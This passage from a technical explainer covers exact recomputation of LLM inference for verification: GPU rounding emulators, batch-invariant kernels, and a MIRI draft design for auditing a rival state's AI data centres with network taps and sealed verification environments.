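The first four rarely change, and the fifth is one whole number for each generated token. If a server mixes prefill and decode in the same pass, it must also record each request's mode and length.

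The list is probably longer for busy servers. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) compared complete sets of logits from vLLM's default mode while varying conditions that change constantly on a server. With Llama 3.1 8B, only 49 of 90 pairs matched when the server split the same prompt into pieces of different sizes for prefill. Only 3 of 14 matched when it reused stored attention values from an earlier request that began with the same text. A provider would therefore have to record where it split each prompt and which stored values it reused. Because an earlier pass produced those values, the verifier might also need the record of that pass.

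Cankaya's list covers only the arithmetic, so the verifier also needs the seed and sampling settings to check how the provider chose its tokens. If it reproduces the logits exactly, it could expect every token to match, instead of the 98 or 99% typical of Token-DiFR.

Exact replay can also take more compute than a prefill pass. Prefill and decode usually round differently, so a verifier using GPUs has to generate the reply one token at a time, in a batch of the recorded size. It could fill the rest of the batch with arbitrary text, but that would take about as much work as rerunning all the real requests, so it is better to rerun those.

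### Predicting a GPU's rounding on an ordinary processor

A verifier may lack the provider's type of chip or distrust it. Cankaya therefore wrote an emulator that runs on ordinary processors and imitates each rounding decision of the GPU and its software.

The emulator must copy how a matrix unit adds. The unit aligns the products to the largest one, cuts off any digits that fall outside a fixed window, and adds what remains as whole numbers. If the window ends at the decimal point and the terms are 100, 0.6 and 0.6, the unit drops both small terms and returns 100, although the exact sum is 101.2. On an A100, the window is 26 binary digits wide.

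For functions such as exponentials, Cankaya ran every possible 32-bit input, about 4.3 billion, through the chip and stored the results. The table for one function takes 4 gigabytes. The emulator also processes the tiles in the same order as the software and rounds to bf16 wherever the GPU does. In places, Nvidia's compiler merges a multiplication and an addition into one step that rounds once instead of twice, and the emulator has to do the same.

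Matching the matrix library was harder because PyTorch normally uses cuBLAS, a closed Nvidia library that selects from many routines according to the shapes of the matrices. Cankaya found no obvious pattern in these selections, so he queried the library and catalogued them for each type of chip. For one model, this takes minutes and the catalogue takes up a few megabytes. He also tested the emulator against CUTLASS, an Nvidia library whose order of addition he could follow directly.

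All the tests used Qwen3-4B, a dense model with 36 layers.

| Part of the model | GPU | Differences between emulator and GPU |
|---|---|---|
| One feed-forward block, CUTLASS | A100, L40, L40S, H100 | None |
| One attention block, 4,000 tokens | A100 | None in 71 million values |
| Whole model, 32 and 250 tokens | A100 | None |
| cuBLAS routines, 100 to 4,000 tokens | A100, L40S | None |
| cuBLAS routines, 250 to 4,000 tokens | H100 | None |
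| cuBLAS routines, 100 tokens | H100 | 37.9% of the values in one matrix product |

The failure on the H100 came from nvjet, a family of proprietary routines that cuBLAS sometimes uses for sequences shorter than 250 tokens. The routines give repeatable results, but Cankaya hasn't worked out their order of addition. He thinks someone could do so by feeding the routines test inputs, as other researchers have done for the matrix units.

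The zero-difference results on four GPUs therefore apply to individual blocks. Cankaya checked the whole model on only one type of chip and only with short texts, whereas an average request on OpenRouter has about 6,000 tokens. The tests show that the method works, but a verifier could not yet use the emulator for a real audit.

The emulator doesn't handle mixture-of-experts models. Cankaya read the code for Qwen3's router and found only operations that the emulator already imitates, so adding support looks feasible. Chips from other companies would need their own profiles, and other researchers have already measured how AMD's matrix units add. Training is a bigger obstacle, because some common routines for updating weights use atomic additions. Deterministic replacements exist, but Cankaya tested only inference.

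### Making batch size irrelevant

A provider doesn't need to record the batch size if it uses batch-invariant kernels. A kernel is a GPU program for one operation, and a batch-invariant kernel adds up each request's numbers in the same order regardless of how many other requests are in the batch. Thinking Machines released a set in September 2025 along with He's explanation of the problem.

For matrix multiplication, the simplest method is to use one routine and one tile size for every batch. Attention is harder, because a server handling a long text has to divide the sum among many processor cores to keep them busy. Ordinary software sets the number of parts based on load, so it might cut 1,000 stored tokens into four parts of 250 when few other requests are running, and into fewer parts when the chip is busy. The batch-invariant version fixes the size of each part. With a size of 256, the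 same text always gives three parts of 256 and one of 232.

Fixing the order gives up some of the tricks that make kernels fast, and estimates of the cost vary widely.

Thinking Machines' deterministic code lost about 20% of performance in matrix multiplication. Cankaya cites this figure as the loss in throughput, but a whole service slowed down more. A server running Qwen3-8B took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests with standard vLLM and 55 seconds with the first deterministic version. An improved attention kernel cut this to 42 seconds, still 62% longer than with standard vLLM. Thinking Machines had not tried hard to optimize the code.

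Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, found that the same kernels slowed matrix multiplication by 63%, from 527 to 194 trillion operations a second. They also found that one request needing a repeatable result can slow down all the others, because the whole batch has to use the slower kernels. A server handling 11 ordinary requests produced 931 tokens a second, but only 415 when one of the 11 needed a repeatable result.

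Developers who wrote their own kernels report much smaller losses. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on the Chinese company DeepSeek's model family, describes replacing cuBLAS throughout with the company's own library. For attention, DeepSeek wrote two kernels that add numbers in exactly the same order. One handles each text on a single core, and the other spreads a text over several cores when too few texts remain to keep the chip busy. *DeepSeek-V4* describes the overhead as "minimal" but gives no figure. *EigenAI* (2026), which describes a service built for verifiable inference, reports an added delay of about 1.8% with a fixed set of software. Both accounts come from the developers, but they suggest that much of the slowdown in the earlier tests came from unoptimized code.

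A server can also get repeatable results from its ordinary kernels. In LLM-42, the server decodes at full speed, then reruns short stretches of tokens in passes of a fixed shape. If a token differs, the server returns to the last matching token and continues from there. More than half of the requests never needed this correction. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads batches so that the kernels always receive the same shapes. It achieved 15 to 324% more throughput than batch-invariant inference on three large models.

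Batch invariance alone does not guarantee identical results. Qin and colleagues tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang on one H200. The table shows how many pairs of logits matched.

| Software | Model | Different batches | Prompt cut differently | Decode against prefill | Reused stored values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, default | Llama 3.1 8B | 177 of 296 | 49 of 90 | 53 of 384 | 3 of 14 |
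| vLLM, batch-invariant | Llama 3.1 8B | all | all | all | all |
| SGLang, deterministic, Triton attention | Llama 3.1 8B | all | all | 3 of 384 | 13 of 14 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, FlashAttention 3 | Gemma 3 4B | 193 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 11 of 14 |
| SGLang, deterministic, FlashAttention 3 | Gemma 3 4B | 206 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 10 of 14 |
| Vosti | both | all | all | all | all |

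The comparison between decode and prefill matters most to a verifier because, if the two agree bit for bit, the verifier can check a reply with a single prefill pass and still require an exact match. vLLM's batch-invariant mode makes this possible for Llama but not for Gemma. Some of Gemma's mismatches occur because the method an attention kernel uses depends on the longest text in the batch.

Qin's team built Vosti, a server that uses fixed kernels, and wrote computer-checked proofs that batching and stored values cannot change its logits. Vosti passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven Llama and Gemma models. It decodes 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but more slowly than the default modes. So far it runs on a single GPU and doesn't support mixture-of-experts models. Its guarantee covers only one combination of hardware and software, so replacing either could change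 the results.

Batch-invariant results contain no evidence of the batch size. Cankaya suggests that an agreement might therefore require kernels whose results depend on a property the verifier wants to check.

### What a verifier gains and gives up

When results are exact, a verifier can use the cryptographic hashes that Ong and colleagues had to reject for TOPLOC. Cankaya proposes hashing a single set of activations, such as the last hidden state at the end of a long reply. A typical hash takes 32 bytes, while TOPLOC stores 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. Almost any change in the calculation alters the hash, so the verifier could detect an 8-bit KV cache from one reply, whereas Token-DiFR needs thousands of tokens. With no false positives, the verifier can also return to the smaller sample of 299 checks when testing for a provider that falsifies 1% of its records.

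In return, the verifier has to reproduce every relevant detail of the provider's system. A reader raised this objection in a comment on *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute*, the version of MIRI's design posted on the online forum LessWrong. The reader argued that the framework, the mathematics libraries, the compiler and every custom kernel must all be exact, and that any update can silently break this, so the operator would have to freeze all its software or keep revalidating it forever. Cankaya replied that inference is already normally repeatable under fixed conditions, and that results don't have to stay the same from one software version to the next. The reader conceded the point for inference but not for training.

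An update doesn't invalidate old records if the verifier keeps the old software and either the right chip or an emulator for it. But the archive can grow quickly. A provider with three types of chip, four software versions and two ways of dividing the model has 24 combinations, and the verifier must confirm that it can reproduce each one. A new version of a closed library such as cuBLAS may also need a new catalogue.

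A verifier that has neither the right chip nor an emulator can only compare results approximately. Cankaya measured which changes can still be detected when an H100 recomputes an A100's work, or the reverse. In prefill, changing the 4-bit format of the weights shifted the results about 27 times as much as changing the chip did, and changing the attention routine shifted them about 10 times as much. Changing the batch size, splitting matrices among chips and switching Marlin off each shifted the results no more than changing the chip did, so a verifier could not detect them.

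Exact recomputation is impractical today for a customer auditing a public service, because companies don't publish their batch sizes or software versions. Statistical tests like DiFR's suit that customer better. An agreement between states could require a small number of large operators to keep the records needed for exact recomputation, and the stakes would justify the work of maintaining them. The operator could also store a short DiFR projection next to each hash with almost no overhead. If the hashes didn't match, the verifier could use the projection to measure how far apart the two runs were.

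### A design for checking a rival's data centre

Cankaya's MIRI working draft, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes how such an agreement might work. Suppose the United States and China agree to run only approved models, or to ban certain uses of them. Each would want to check the other's data centres without exposing its own weights or its customers' data. The draft calls for equipment that fits existing data centres and takes weeks or months to install. Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept the equipment only if it costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

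The design separates collecting evidence from examining it:

1. Devices called network taps copy all the traffic that enters or leaves a group of AI servers. They compute a hash of each slice of traffic without interpreting its contents.
2. The hashes leave through an optical splitter, a piece of fused glass that sends the same light to both sides. The provider recomputes them to make sure that the taps send out nothing else.
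3. The provider keeps the traffic, or the means to reproduce it, and writes a manifest. This states which slices contain which requests and replies, and how the servers computed them.
4. At any later time, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The provider must then deliver the matching data to a sealed environment inside its own data centre, along with the weights and the recorded settings.
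5. Computers in the sealed environment check the data against the hashes, rerun the calculation and examine whether the agreement allowed it.
6. Once these computers agree, a short verdict leaves through another splitter.

The sealed environment contains at least three sets of computers from different supply chains. The provider trusts one, the verifier another and a third party the last. Checking powerful AI chips for hidden functions is extremely difficult, so each side relies on a much simpler computer of its own. That computer can pass the heavy calculations to an ordinary AI chip but withholds the provider's claimed result, so a compromised chip would have no answer to copy.

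Exact recomputation matters here because the computers come from different suppliers. If the computers rounded differently, their results would differ slightly, and the two states would have to argue about how much difference to accept.

Nuclear arms control offers precedents. The CIVET system analysed radiation measurements from warheads and showed inspectors only a pass or a fail. According to Cankaya, researchers in that field also spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. His design therefore needs no mutually trusted chip, and the two sides share only simple optical components that either can inspect. *If you can't trust then verify*, an August 2026 post that restates the design for general readers, describes how American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, X-raying every container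 large enough to hold a banned missile.

Cankaya's alternative to the sealed environment is a zero-knowledge proof. Using zkLLM's 2024 speed, he calculates that 100 GPUs in a fleet of 200,000 could prove about 11,000 requests a day for a 13-billion-parameter model. But these proofs use whole numbers, so to reproduce a server's floating-point output exactly, a proof would have to include something like the emulator. Nobody has shown how much computation that would take.

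The system doesn't exist yet. Taps and optical splitters are sold commercially, but engineers would have to combine them and test the result against attack. The draft also assumes that recorded activity can explain nearly all the traffic leaving a server. Much of that traffic consists of logins, file transfers and other housekeeping, and Cankaya asks readers how realistic the assumption is.

### Work that never enters the record

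Random sampling can reveal false records but not missing ones. If 5% of a data centre's work leaves no record, even 300,000 clean checks won't reveal it.

The design tries to make the record complete by controlling the boundary around the servers. For inference, a few hundred chips can form a closed group that keeps the heavy traffic between them inside, while prompts and replies have to cross a tap. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), by Cankaya and four colleagues, describes taps whose hashes are checked by processors on both sides. Because the taps record all traffic that crosses them, the provider can't hide a job just by leaving it off the list. If no declared job accounts for bytes leaving the group, the verifier has found a discrepancy, even without knowing what the bytes mean.

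This works only if the taps cover every connection. The draft therefore calls for guards, cameras, cabling inspections, and shielding against other forms of communication. Cankaya considers a perfect seal unrealistic, so he aims to limit unmonitored communication to a rate too low to be useful.

The verifier could also check the servers' memory by requesting random pieces of the data that the provider says is there and timing the response. In a stricter version, it would fill the memory with random data, leaving no room for anything else, and then check that all of it was still there. Filling the working memory of a whole group would take tens of minutes, and filling its disks would take hours. Cankaya treats these checks as optional, and he knows of no demonstration that response times measured over a network can distinguish one server's memory from another's.

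Finally, the verifier could compare the recorded work with what the hardware was capable of. Exact replay confirms the batch sizes and software, which allows a better estimate of how long each job should have taken. A large gap between recorded work and capacity would call for an explanation, but it wouldn't prove that the provider had hidden anything, since servers are often idle when demand is low. The draft doesn't yet specify how large a gap should cause concern.

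None of these measures applies to a data centre that the verifier doesn't know about. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* treats undeclared computing resources as out of scope. On LessWrong, a reader objected that the design at least needs a trustworthy way to track chips. Cankaya agreed that this was a very important problem and said that the solutions looked more political than technical. Confidence about a country as a whole therefore also depends on chip inventories and intelligence.

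Training would be harder to check than inference, because the closed group might have to include every chip in the training run and the verifier could not just rerun a single reply. *If you can't trust then verify* points out that checking one stretch of training could mean reconfiguring the whole data centre and repeating the work from the last saved copy of the model. The paper speculates that newer methods, in which separate groups of machines train for long periods between exchanges, would let a verifier rerun one group's work at a time.

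### When a rerun doesn't match

The draft distinguishes three ways in which a check can fail.

| What happens | What it means |
|---|---|
| The provider can't produce the data, or the data don't match the hash | The provider has failed the check |
| The data match, but the rerun gives a different output | The settings were wrong, something malfunctioned, or the job was not the one claimed |
| The computers in the sealed environment disagree | No verdict leaves, and the two sides investigate the disagreement |

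A missing file is the clearest case, because the provider knew that it had to keep the data and the comparison involves no floating-point arithmetic. The other two failures need an investigation, which Cankaya treats as partly a political question and leaves out of scope. *If you can't trust then verify* suggests that a neutral party's computer in the sealed environment could assess how serious the apparent violation is, or that a team could travel to the site.

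Exact recomputation would give those investigators better evidence than a statistical test. Cankaya's experiments suggest how they could use it. The investigators would first repeat the rerun on a second machine, in case the verifier's equipment was at fault. They would then try settings close to the recorded ones, such as the previous CUDA version or a batch with one more request. If one of these reproduced the hash, the investigators could be almost certain that the provider had run the claimed model and recorded a setting wrongly.

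If no setting worked, the size of the difference could still help narrow down the cause. A gap of a few percent in the activations might point to an unrecorded software change, and a much larger one to different weights or a different prompt. But the size of the gap can't show whether someone entered a wrong setting carelessly or on purpose. To judge that, investigators would have to look at who benefited, whether the provider reported the problem itself and whether it recurred after a correction.

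They would also need to know how often honest systems fail the checks. Suppose joint testing before the agreement found one unexplained mismatch in 10,000 checks. At 3,200 checks a day, the two sides should expect about ten mismatches a month. If the faults were independent, 25 or more in a month would happen by chance only about once in 40,000 months. But a faulty server could cause many mismatches at once, so even a high count would justify only an investigation, not an accusation.

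Checking what a model was used for is less exact. The draft proposes "inspector agents", AI systems that read the sampled requests and judge whether the agreement allowed them. Readers on LessWrong objected that such inspectors would often be wrong and that the two sides would learn to ignore their alarms. Even with exact arithmetic, an inspector that wrongly flagged 1% of permitted requests would raise about 32 false alarms in a daily sample of 3,200.

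The objection is much weaker for a rule about which models may run. Exact recomputation can establish, for each sampled job, whether the server used an approved set of weights, which is a question of fact. A first agreement would therefore be easier to enforce if it limited which models each side could run and postponed rules about their use until the inspectors' error rate was known to be low.
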